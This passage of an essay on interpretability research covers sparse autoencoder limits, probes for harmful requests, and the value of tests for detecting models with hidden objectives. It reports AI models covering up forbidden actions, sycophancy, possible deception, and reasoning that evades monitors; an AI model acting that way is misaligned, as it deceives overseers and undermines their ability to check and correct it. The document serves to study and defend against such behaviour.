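In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence against a fixed set of units. If there were one, a large SAE should find the same units as a small SAE, plus some that the small one had missed. But when they trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, many latents decomposed into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. In the invented chat model, for example, a large SAE might have a single latent for unknown tennis players, while a small one has separate latents for unknown names and for tennis. They also combined dictionaries of different sizes and showed that the smaller ones were incomplete. They recommend either looking for the units in some other way or choosing whatever SAE size suits the task.

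The training data matter too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the usual amount of data with SAEs trained on a hundredth as much. In one comparison, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 99.5 per cent of the model's performance when the SAE was trained on the small dataset, and 99.7 per cent when it was trained on the full one. But similar scores don't guarantee that the two SAEs will learn the same features.

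This shows that today's SAEs don't reliably find fixed units in networks, though such units may still exist. So a researcher who reports that a model has a feature for unknown tennis players should probably say which SAE found it.

### Plain probes detected harmful requests better

The practical hypothesis was easier to test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected a probe made from a few meaningful latents to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe, which uses every activation. They reasoned that, with fewer inputs, the probe would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data. They tested this on requests with harmful intent.

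They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, such as repeating a text in capitals. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

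The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts but were clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE's reconstruction left out some of the necessary information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the real activations, the probe's AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have thought the reconstruction was almost perfect.

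One task could have been an unlucky choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, on questions ranging from whether a headline was on the front page to whether one sentence follows from another. They also made the problems harder in ways that might favour SAEs, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one of the two answers rare, mislabelling up to half the examples, or changing the kind of text between training and testing.

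In their main comparison, the researchers chose probes the way someone who just wanted a good one would. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe, picked the one that did best on a validation set, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAEs are useful, the AUC should rise. With plentiful data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC fell slightly. With little data or unbalanced answers, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference. For wrong labels and changed text, where a validation set would mislead, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and the SAE probe had no advantage.

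One failure shows why meaningful latents may not generalize to new data. A latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French words. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but didn't indicate that the latent would miss the phrase in French.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues could partly explain why. That study took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas many probes read only the last token. When they tried this on 60 of their datasets, the advantage depended on what they compared it with:

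| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | How often the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either | Either | 8.7% |

The other practical uses did no better. SAE latents did badly at steering in AxBench, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Farrell and others in which fixing the values of relevant latents was less effective than simpler ways of making a model unlearn dangerous biology. One exception is a study mentioned by Google DeepMind, in which SAEs were better at recognising personal information, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

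These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to probe for concepts that people can already name, but weaker evidence against the idea of meaningful units. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this comparison, because the model may have no direction for something like logical entailment, and other complex concepts could be mixtures of many units, so a probe limited to a few units would miss most of the concept. Smith and colleagues similarly came to doubt their prediction because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, even in a model that has such concepts.

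### The error that larger dictionaries left

Larger dictionaries did reduce the error, and Gao and colleagues measured how fast. They trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents, and found that a formula with two parts fitted the results best:

error = A × n^(−α) + B

The first part shrinks as the number of latents n grows, while B doesn't depend on n. A, α and B all depend on how many latents may be active at once. For 128 active latents, their published values give roughly these shares of the variation in the activations:

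| Latents in the dictionary | Error that shrinks | Error that stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| 1 million | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 16 million | 5% | 18% | 23% |

The 18 per cent is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an infinite dictionary, but the formula fitted substantially worse without such a term.

The importance of the missing part is hard to judge from a percentage, so Gao and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of its own activations at one layer. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-4. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a measure that many other researchers used, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

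*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that at most some of the missing part was made up of many rare features that a bigger dictionary would eventually include. The paper separated the error into a part that a linear formula could predict from the activations and a part that it couldn't. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew many times larger, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. New SAEs trained on that part alone had latents that were harder to interpret, which suggests that it contained few undiscovered features.

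In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. If activations lie on a curved surface, an SAE has to cover it with flat pieces. Using more pieces helps, but the number needed grows quickly with the dimension of the surface, and a sharper curve leaves larger gaps. They compared 844 SAEs across all 68 layers of the same two models and found that the shape of the activations predicted how much a layer would benefit from a larger dictionary. They then varied dimension and curvature separately on artificial surfaces. Dimension determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained in the largest dictionaries. If this is right, the old hypothesis failed for a reason that researchers can now measure before they train a larger SAE.

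### What people still use SAEs for

SAEs have done better when nobody knew what to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) points out that probing and steering require choosing a concept first, whereas an SAE can reveal concepts nobody has thought of. On this view, the negative results are weak evidence about how well SAEs discover concepts, which is the use that suits them best. For example, Ferrando and colleagues came across a latent for unknown names while studying why models make things up.

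Smith and colleagues made a smaller discovery during their failed test. One of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They fixed this before the final comparison, so the linear probe that outperformed the SAE also benefited from a correction the SAE had prompted.

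Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, a latent for punctuation scored 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text often differed from the official labels and turned out to be right. An ordinary probe also revealed the punctuation problem when the researchers followed Neel Nanda's suggestion to run it over a large collection of other text and see where it was most active. They had first thought only an SAE could have shown them these faults. The SAE was still much easier to use, and the ordinary probe might miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important.

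Anthropic still uses SAEs in its safety work. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe the usual procedure, which is to find a transcript where a model behaves worryingly, see which latents are active, and then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or trace the causes. The main difficulty is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, many of them about syntax or particular words.

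They therefore trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. In one test, a model answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary SAE's latents for this answer were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's included one for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the new latents as the better description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. The new latents were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74 per cent correct compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary latents, which often included exact words from the text.

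### What the failure paid for, and at what price

Reusable tools are the most visible gain. Google DeepMind published hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 under the name Gemma Scope, and three papers, by Engels, Kantamneni and Zaher and their respective colleagues, used them without having to train their own. But all three papers investigated what is wrong with SAEs, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had built SAEs. The tools are a gain mainly when somebody uses them to learn something else, as Ferrando and colleagues did. They could also have been trained with less compute. If a hundredth of the training data gives similar scores, much of the training went toward improvements that the available tests could barely detect.

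The failure also gave developers who want to detect harmful requests good reason to start with a linear probe rather than an SAE. No single result could have established this, because supporters of SAEs could reasonably have replied that a better one would work. Kantamneni and colleagues weakened that reply by comparing eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did very slightly better at probing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

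The same comparison suggests that ruling out the option took more work than necessary, since a probing test with the oldest design would have given much the same answer. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind named its main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Looking back, it says that its progress would have been much faster if it had used proxy tasks instead of reconstruction error. This is probably right, though an early failure would have been less convincing, because the extra year also produced evidence that the obvious improvements didn't help.

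Some of the new tests were useful. Smith and colleagues noticed that a useless SAE could get an excellent score on the usual measure of interpretability, which averages over all latents. Almost every latent could stand for one pair of words, which is easy to describe, while a few incomprehensible latents that were nearly always active did all the reconstruction. They now also weight each latent by how often it is active. Farrell's unlearning experiment became part of a standard set of SAE tests, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) runs a null test on every SAE that it compares. Researchers could hardly have found problems specific to SAEs without working on SAEs, but they could have used strong baselines and untouched test data from the start, since both have been standard in machine learning for decades.

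The project also trained people. Kramár and Engels, who both worked on the negative results, later helped build the misuse probes for Gemini, and Kantamneni worked on natural language autoencoders. Google DeepMind thinks that experience with activations and testing rival explanations transfers well to other safety problems. But not all of this counts in favour of SAEs, because the same people would have learned a lot from almost any difficult project. If they had spent 2024 building probes, they might have had better probes a year earlier.

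Of the gains from a failed hypothesis, unexpected observations are the hardest to value. Anyone can now find a direction for unknown names with a few hundred examples and a simple probe, but only because they know it might be there. Similarly, with the full stops in the ChatGPT data, the simpler method appeared after researchers had learned from the SAE what to look for. Smith and colleagues were also surprised by how well linear probes worked, but they needed only the baseline to discover this.

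### When "we learned something" is an excuse

A sceptic could say that this way of judging research would justify any project. Every failure leaves behind some code and experienced people, and rules out at least the approach that failed. If those count as success, no result could show that the work was a waste of time, and the people doing it would have no reason to stop.

This is a good objection, and the gains above don't answer it, because they were listed after the fact. The objection is weaker when researchers commit in advance to a prediction, a baseline and a stopping point.

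To test a hypothesis, a prediction has to follow from it. Smith and colleagues predicted that probes made from a few SAE latents would do better on unfamiliar prompts, so they changed their minds when the prediction failed. They changed them less than they might have, because they realised afterwards that a perfect SAE could have failed too. They could have noticed this before the experiment by asking what they would conclude if the prediction failed. The goal of scaling SAEs to larger models was a worse test, because the team achieved it and still didn't know whether SAEs were useful.

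The baseline has to be a serious attempt to do as well without the new method. Kantamneni and Engels say that they wanted SAEs to win, and that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good alternative. SAEs once seemed to do better on very noisy datasets, but only because the researchers had chosen the best method for each dataset from the test results. When they had to choose in advance, they couldn't reliably tell which method would be better.

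The weakest part of the SAE research was deciding when to stop. Researchers could always reduce the reconstruction error a little further, and nobody knew what level would be good enough. Under Google DeepMind's present time limit for exploratory projects, its researchers would have had to decide several times during 2024 whether to continue.

The developer of the chat model could write the commitment in a few lines. A probe made from at most 16 latents should recognise unfamiliar names from countries outside the training data better than a linear probe trained on the same examples. If it doesn't do so within two weeks, the developer will use the linear probe, so even a failure would settle which tool to use.

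Such a rule can also stop good work too early. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and Kantamneni and Engels note that many great scientific advances took years to produce results. The rule should therefore specify what has to stop. The evidence from 2025 was enough reason to stop using SAEs as probes for known concepts and to stop treating lower reconstruction error as progress in itself, but not to stop testing specific explanations of why SAEs fail, such as the curvature of the activations.

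## How much to invest in understanding under uncertainty

A two-week rule limits the waste from any one project, but companies and funders also have to decide which projects to start without knowing which will succeed. They can compare projects by their value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a company has a new model with a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, such as a hidden objective. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Releasing the model gains 10 if it is sound and loses 100 if it is flawed. Holding it back gains and loses nothing. Without a test, releasing it is worth

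0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

on average, so the company should hold it back.

With a perfect test, the company could release the model if it is sound and hold it back otherwise. This policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Holding every model back is worth 0, so the test is worth 9.

A more realistic test catches 70 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. The chance that the model is sound and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that it is flawed and passes is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the company releases only a model that passes, the test is worth

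0.81 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 5.1

A test that can't change the decision is worth nothing. With these gains and losses, releasing a model makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1 per cent. If the company had initially put the chance at 1 per cent, it would have released the model without a test. A flag from the 70 per cent test would raise the chance only to 6.6 per cent, which is still low enough that the company should release the model. The test is also worth nothing to a company that has already decided to release the model whatever the result.

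Some tests are too weak to change the decision. If the chance of a flaw is 10 per cent and the test wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models, the test must catch more than 19 per cent of flaws before a pass justifies a release. A single auditing agent in Bricken and colleagues' work found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, which would be too low here. Pooling the agents raised the rate to 42 per cent, which would make the test worth 2.3.

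Trusting a bad test is worse than having no test. If the company believes its test catches 70 per cent of flaws, but it catches only 10 per cent, releasing the models that pass will lose 0.9 on average. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a similar danger in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Researchers had edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then also gave directions to Rome, as if they had replaced the fact. But if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, such a model might also say Rome. The edit could have drowned out the old fact without removing it. A company that made the same mistake about bioweapons could publish a model's weights believing the knowledge was gone, and other people could recover it.

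Most research projects don't produce a working test. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of producing the 70 per cent test, it is worth 0.1 × 5.1 = 0.51 per decision of this kind, or about 10 over 20 such decisions, before subtracting expenses and the value of what the same people could have done instead. A simpler test that catches 40 per cent of flaws would be worth 2.1 per decision. If they had a 50 per cent chance of building it, that project would be worth 1.05 per decision, about twice as much as the first.

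### When a second test helps

The company may already have a test, and then a new one is worth only what it adds. Suppose the second test is exactly as accurate as the first, and the company holds a model back if either test flags it:

| Errors of the second test | Sound models that pass both | Flawed models that pass both | Value of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first's | 90% | 30% | 5.1 |
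| Independent of the first's | 81% | 9% | 6.4 |

The second test adds about 1.3 if its errors are independent and nothing if it makes the same mistakes.

Two tests of a model's behaviour could easily fail together, because a model that recognises one as a test may recognise the other too. Google DeepMind therefore counts "decorrelated evidence", meaning evidence with different errors, among the advantages of interpretability. But looking inside a model doesn't guarantee such evidence. If a flawed model never considers a harmful action during a test, its activations may contain no more sign of the flaw than its answers do.

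Nanda compares good safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a failure gets through only if the holes line up. He thinks no one should expect any area of safety research to prove that a model isn't deceptive, but that a moderately reliable way to detect deception would still be very valuable.

### The case for complete understanding

Gao's case for aiming higher, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, has roughly four premises:

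1. AGI will probably be very different from current models, so knowledge that applies beyond them is especially valuable.
2. People who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of keeping it working, or at least of knowing when it is about to fail.
3. Research can make progress towards complete understanding, even if nobody knows whether it is possible.
4. Research should make big bets with big payoffs, and few payoffs are as big as this one.

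The first premise supports seeking general knowledge more than complete knowledge, because a full account of one network would include many details that apply only to that network. Google DeepMind says it is hard to predict what will carry over to new kinds of AI, and that much of the field's existing work doesn't carry over well. It suggests that people who expect a big change should study subjects, such as superposition, that have stayed relevant for years and across different designs.

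The second premise is the most convincing. Gao compares fixing a model without understanding it to toggling settings in broken software until it works. He adds that many less ambitious methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough. But warning of a failure requires understanding only what the method depends on, which may be a small part of the model. Someone who knew that the developer's steering direction tracked foreign-looking surnames could have predicted that it would fail on Susan Miller, without knowing how the chat model does arithmetic.

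For the third premise, Gao hopes to work up from small models. A fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Experts disagree widely about how much remains to be understood. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire was long pessimistic about detailed understanding but now thinks that researchers have been misreading networks. His example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cars and cats. The two seemed unrelated, but he says the neuron detects a V shape that they share. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. One reinterpreted neuron is a reason to re-examine others, but it is weak evidence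 of how many will turn out to be so simple.

Whether the fourth premise justifies the bet depends on the stakes. In the company's case, the ambitious project has a 5 per cent chance of producing a perfect test, which is worth 0.45 per decision. The modest project has a 30 per cent chance of producing the 70 per cent test, which is worth 1.53. The ambitious project would need a 17 per cent chance of success to match that.

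But if releasing a flawed model would lose 10,000 instead of 100, the test that catches 70 per cent of flaws is worth nothing. A model that passes it still has a 3.6 per cent chance of a flaw, which is now far too high, so the company would hold the model back whatever the result. The perfect test is still worth 9, but even a test with no false alarms would have to catch more than 99.1 per cent of flaws to be worth anything. This is the strongest argument for ambition, because when a mistake would be catastrophic, moderately good evidence may never be enough to justify a release.

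Nanda's layers are another way to get there. Five of the 70 per cent tests, with fully independent errors, would together be worth about 2.9 to a company that released only models that passed all five. The argument for complete understanding is therefore weaker if researchers can find several tests that fail for different reasons. Nobody has shown that they can do this for a deceptive model.

### Where the next researcher helps most

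Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious work to stop. It calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and claims that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on safety tasks with modern models. These positions are compatible because the first few people to work on a difficult problem can be very valuable even if the hundredth adds little.

The team has three main reasons. Partial understanding has already proved useful, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. The team also thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it especially values work that would be useful by then. Finally, because many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven research most, the team expects the field to do more of it than its value justifies.

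Short timelines reduce the expected value of slow research. If there is a 60 per cent chance that dangerous systems will arrive within five years, an eight-year project has at least a 60 per cent chance of finishing too late, so its expected value is at most 40 per cent of what it would be if it were certain to finish in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in April 2025 that something like an "MRI for AI" was five to ten years away. Nanda doubts that deep and reliable understanding will arrive before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems.

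The claim about researchers' tastes is harder to check, and the team admits it can't easily tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. But Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. The field had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. One commenter on the team's post goes further and suggests that if too little time is left for the research, more researchers should move into policy and activism to secure more time.

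The commenter who cited Newton and Darwin objects to choosing projects this way, arguing that researchers who pick only work with foreseeable benefits will miss the most important discoveries. This may well be true, but it doesn't help much in choosing between projects. If nobody can predict which curiosity-driven research will lead to great discoveries, we can't assume that complete reverse-engineering will. The argument supports funding many kinds of curiosity-driven research, including some unrelated to circuits.

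Another participant replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental, engineering-style work. The commenter answered that relying on such work to make AI safe means relying on luck, and that it can also do harm. The commenter would like more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, let people know in advance that a system was safe. The other participant thinks that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can know beforehand that they will. They disagree partly about the stakes in the company's example. A collection of helpful but uncertain methods isn't enough if people must be almost certain that a system is safe before they release it, but anything that lowers the risk is worth having if companies will release it regardless.

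### What the sceptics say

Sceptics have argued since at least 2023 that other methods are better for almost everything people want to do with interpretability. The evidence is mixed. Prompting usually beats steering, and the best tools in AuditBench were black-box. But probes can detect misuse nearly as well as a second language model while using a tiny fraction of the compute.

They also complain that interpretability explains things only after somebody else has discovered them, as happened with grokking. This was a fair description of much early work, but it is no longer true of all interpretability research. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network would go back to memorising, which nobody had yet seen, and Gao and colleagues predicted their model's mistakes on long nested lists.

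A third argument is that a list of a model's features may not reveal whether it is dangerous, since a feature for guns is just as useful for spotting them as for helping somebody buy one. A model might also have no plan to deceive anybody until it meets a good opportunity, so there would be nothing to find beforehand. Tests of behaviour have the same limit. Investigators need to put the model in situations where the opportunity arises, whichever tools they use.

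Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, say that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and blame a flawed foundational assumption. Their claim is too strong if it covers all mechanistic work, since the circuit for known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku explained why the model made up a paper title for a half-familiar researcher. The weaker claim that the field has produced little for the effort is harder to dismiss, especially after the experience with SAEs.

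*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment, so there may be no shortcut. This is good advice for most purposes, but it fails for dangerous models, whose behaviour people most want to predict. Nobody can safely run a dangerous model in the real world to see what happens, and a model that recognises an imitation of the real world may behave differently there.

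Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to several such objections. Some sceptics think that faithful explanations of better models will become too complicated to be useful. Potts answers that people built neural networks and can inspect them completely, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. Complete access is an advantage, but ARC had it for its 432-parameter network and still couldn't explain the network's accuracy.

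Potts takes the safety objection most seriously. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with better training and a new system prompt, without finding a circuit. In August 2025 Potts concluded that he still had no safety success story. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came soon afterwards and is a better candidate for one, though its steering experiments left some doubt about what caused the misbehaviour.

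He also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial testing by large, diverse teams of people and AIs. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, to strengthen those tests and to prepare for when they start to fail. This fits the value-of-information argument, because a second method is most valuable when the first is about to get worse.

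Potts's final argument is less convincing. He points out that people once thought number theory and neural networks were obscure and irrelevant. But a list of neglected fields that later became important leaves out the ones that stayed unimportant, so a funder can't use it to estimate how often such investments succeed.

### When understanding makes models stronger

Potts lists ways that interpretability has improved AI, in reply to sceptics who say it doesn't. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of looking inside image models to find a better model. More recently, research on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. Researchers also studied what transformers had learned and used this to improve how the models keep track of word order, which helped the models handle much longer texts.

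Someone worried about AI arriving too soon would count the items on the same list as drawbacks. ARC's explanation of its ten-parameter network showed how to build a version that never makes mistakes, and a complete explanation of a frontier model could presumably show how to build a stronger one. If faster progress left companies less time to prepare, and so raised the chance of a serious flaw from 10 to 15 per cent, the 70 per cent test would be worth 3.15 instead of 5.1.

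A commenter on Google DeepMind's post makes this point about curiosity in general, and argues that because curiosity was one of the main drivers of AI progress, encouraging researchers to follow theirs could make things worse. The commenter who cited Newton and Darwin replies that the field advanced fastest after it paused its attempt to understand thinking and began optimising for measurable results. The two commenters could each be right about a different period.

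This drawback matters less if others would have found the same improvements anyway. Large companies already search for them directly, and interpretability has contributed only a small part of recent progress, so the drawback has probably been modest so far. It would be larger for the complete understanding that Gao wants, because that would include understanding what limits a model's abilities. Researchers can reduce it by choosing questions that matter more for safety than for performance, such as how to detect a hidden objective.

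### Why a field should spread its bets

Economists have long argued that private companies spend too little on basic research. In 1959 Richard Nelson pointed out that the results often have unexpected uses, so the company that paid for the research usually can't capture most of the benefit. He thought companies with many different products had more reason to pay, because they were more likely to be able to use a surprising result. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow added that information is costly to produce but cheap to copy, and hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it. He expected the shortfall to be largest for the most basic research.

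If a company published a reliable way to detect hidden objectives, its competitors and the public would get most of the benefit. That is a reason for governments and charities to fund such work and for companies to share the cost. Companies also have some reasons of their own to invest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

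Nelson and Arrow's argument is compatible with Google DeepMind's view that curiosity-driven research is over-represented. Nelson and Arrow wrote about how much money goes into basic research, while Google DeepMind is writing about how interpretability researchers spend their time. A society could have too few interpretability researchers and still have too large a share of them doing curiosity-driven work.

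The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied that second problem in 1990. He showed that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on a method that each of them considers less promising. Suppose four teams can work on either of two approaches to detecting hidden objectives, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. The numbers are again invented:

| Teams on task-focused work | Teams on complete understanding | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
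|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 62% | – | 62% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 2 | 55% | 26% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 30% | 58% |

A team that wants to use the approach with the best chance of success will always choose task-focused work, and if all four teams reason this way, the field ends up in the first row. The field would do better if one team switched approaches, which would lower task-focused work's chance of success by only 2 percentage points.

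Kitcher also noticed that less noble motives, such as the desire for credit, can help. Suppose the teams that work on a successful approach share the credit equally. The fourth team on task-focused work can expect a quarter of 62 per cent, or 15.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if it works on complete understanding alone. It should therefore switch, while the other three should stay.

The best division depends on the numbers, and the argument doesn't favour an equal split. Dividing the investment is also less beneficial if both approaches would fail for the same reason, for example if a new kind of AI makes all current methods obsolete. In that case the field should invest in other approaches as well.

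Bau's story about Venice illustrates how practical and theoretical research can support each other. In 1609 Galileo improved the telescope and showed the Venetian senators ships that were still far out at sea, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau first described this as idle curiosity, but changed the text after a reader objected that Galileo had long wondered whether the Earth goes round the Sun. So Galileo was paid for the telescope's practical use, and then used it to pursue an old theoretical question. Interpretability could work the same way if researchers who build probes and auditing tools for companies also have time to use them on questions that no company has asked.

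### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks fully. The main reason is that safety work now needs interpretability for existing problems. After Claude and other systems attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators had to work out what the models had been "thinking" and explain it to the public. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations.

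Another reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, people who read its text will miss more.

In the company's example, when reading the model's reasoning catches 70 per cent of flaws, an independent internal test of the same quality adds about 1.3. If reading the reasoning catches only 20 per cent, it is worth just 0.1 by itself, and the same internal test adds 5. The test's value nearly quadruples because reading the reasoning catches fewer flaws.

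These are mostly reasons to think that other work has become more urgent. None of them implies that full understanding is impossible.

The change also affects Google DeepMind's advice about what the next researcher should work on. The team argued for more task-focused work in December 2025, when it believed that most of the field still preferred curiosity-driven research. Another of the largest teams has since moved toward task-focused work too. By Kitcher's reasoning, each such move makes the neglected approach more attractive to the next researcher. A commenter on Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, but Gao replied that he was speaking only for himself. If only a few people pursue an approach, the field can lose it without anyone deciding to abandon it.

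### If AI systems do the research

Ambitious research may go faster if AI systems can do much of it. Another commenter on Gao's post says that a project should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, research that seems very limited today could still be worth continuing, partly because it gives automated researchers something to build on.

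Suppose complete understanding would take ten years at today's speed, but after two years AI makes the research five times faster. The remaining eight years of work then take 1.6 years, and the project finishes after 3.6 years. But AI can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Suppose those are six years away at today's speed. If that work also becomes five times faster after two years, they will arrive after 2.8 years, before the project finishes. If it becomes only twice as fast, they will arrive after four years, shortly after the project finishes. So automation lets a slow project finish in time only if it speeds up understanding much more than it speeds up AI development, or if people deliberately slow AI development.

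Automation also makes each attempt cheaper. A project worth 0.51 per decision isn't worth doing if it costs 1, but it is if AI labour cuts the cost to 0.1. Researchers could then try many more unlikely ideas, and would have less need to argue about which one to staff next. They would still need people or trustworthy AI systems to check the results, and checking could become the main expense.

Projects where a computer can score each attempt will probably gain the most. Chen and colleagues' agents had such scores for alignment training, and ARC's estimation challenge provides them too, although it belongs to the ambitious side of the field. But given a vague aim such as "understand how the model represents people", an agent could produce thousands of plausible explanations that nobody has time to test. Turning such aims into tests that are hard to cheat is therefore a good use of researchers'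 time now, whichever approach they prefer.
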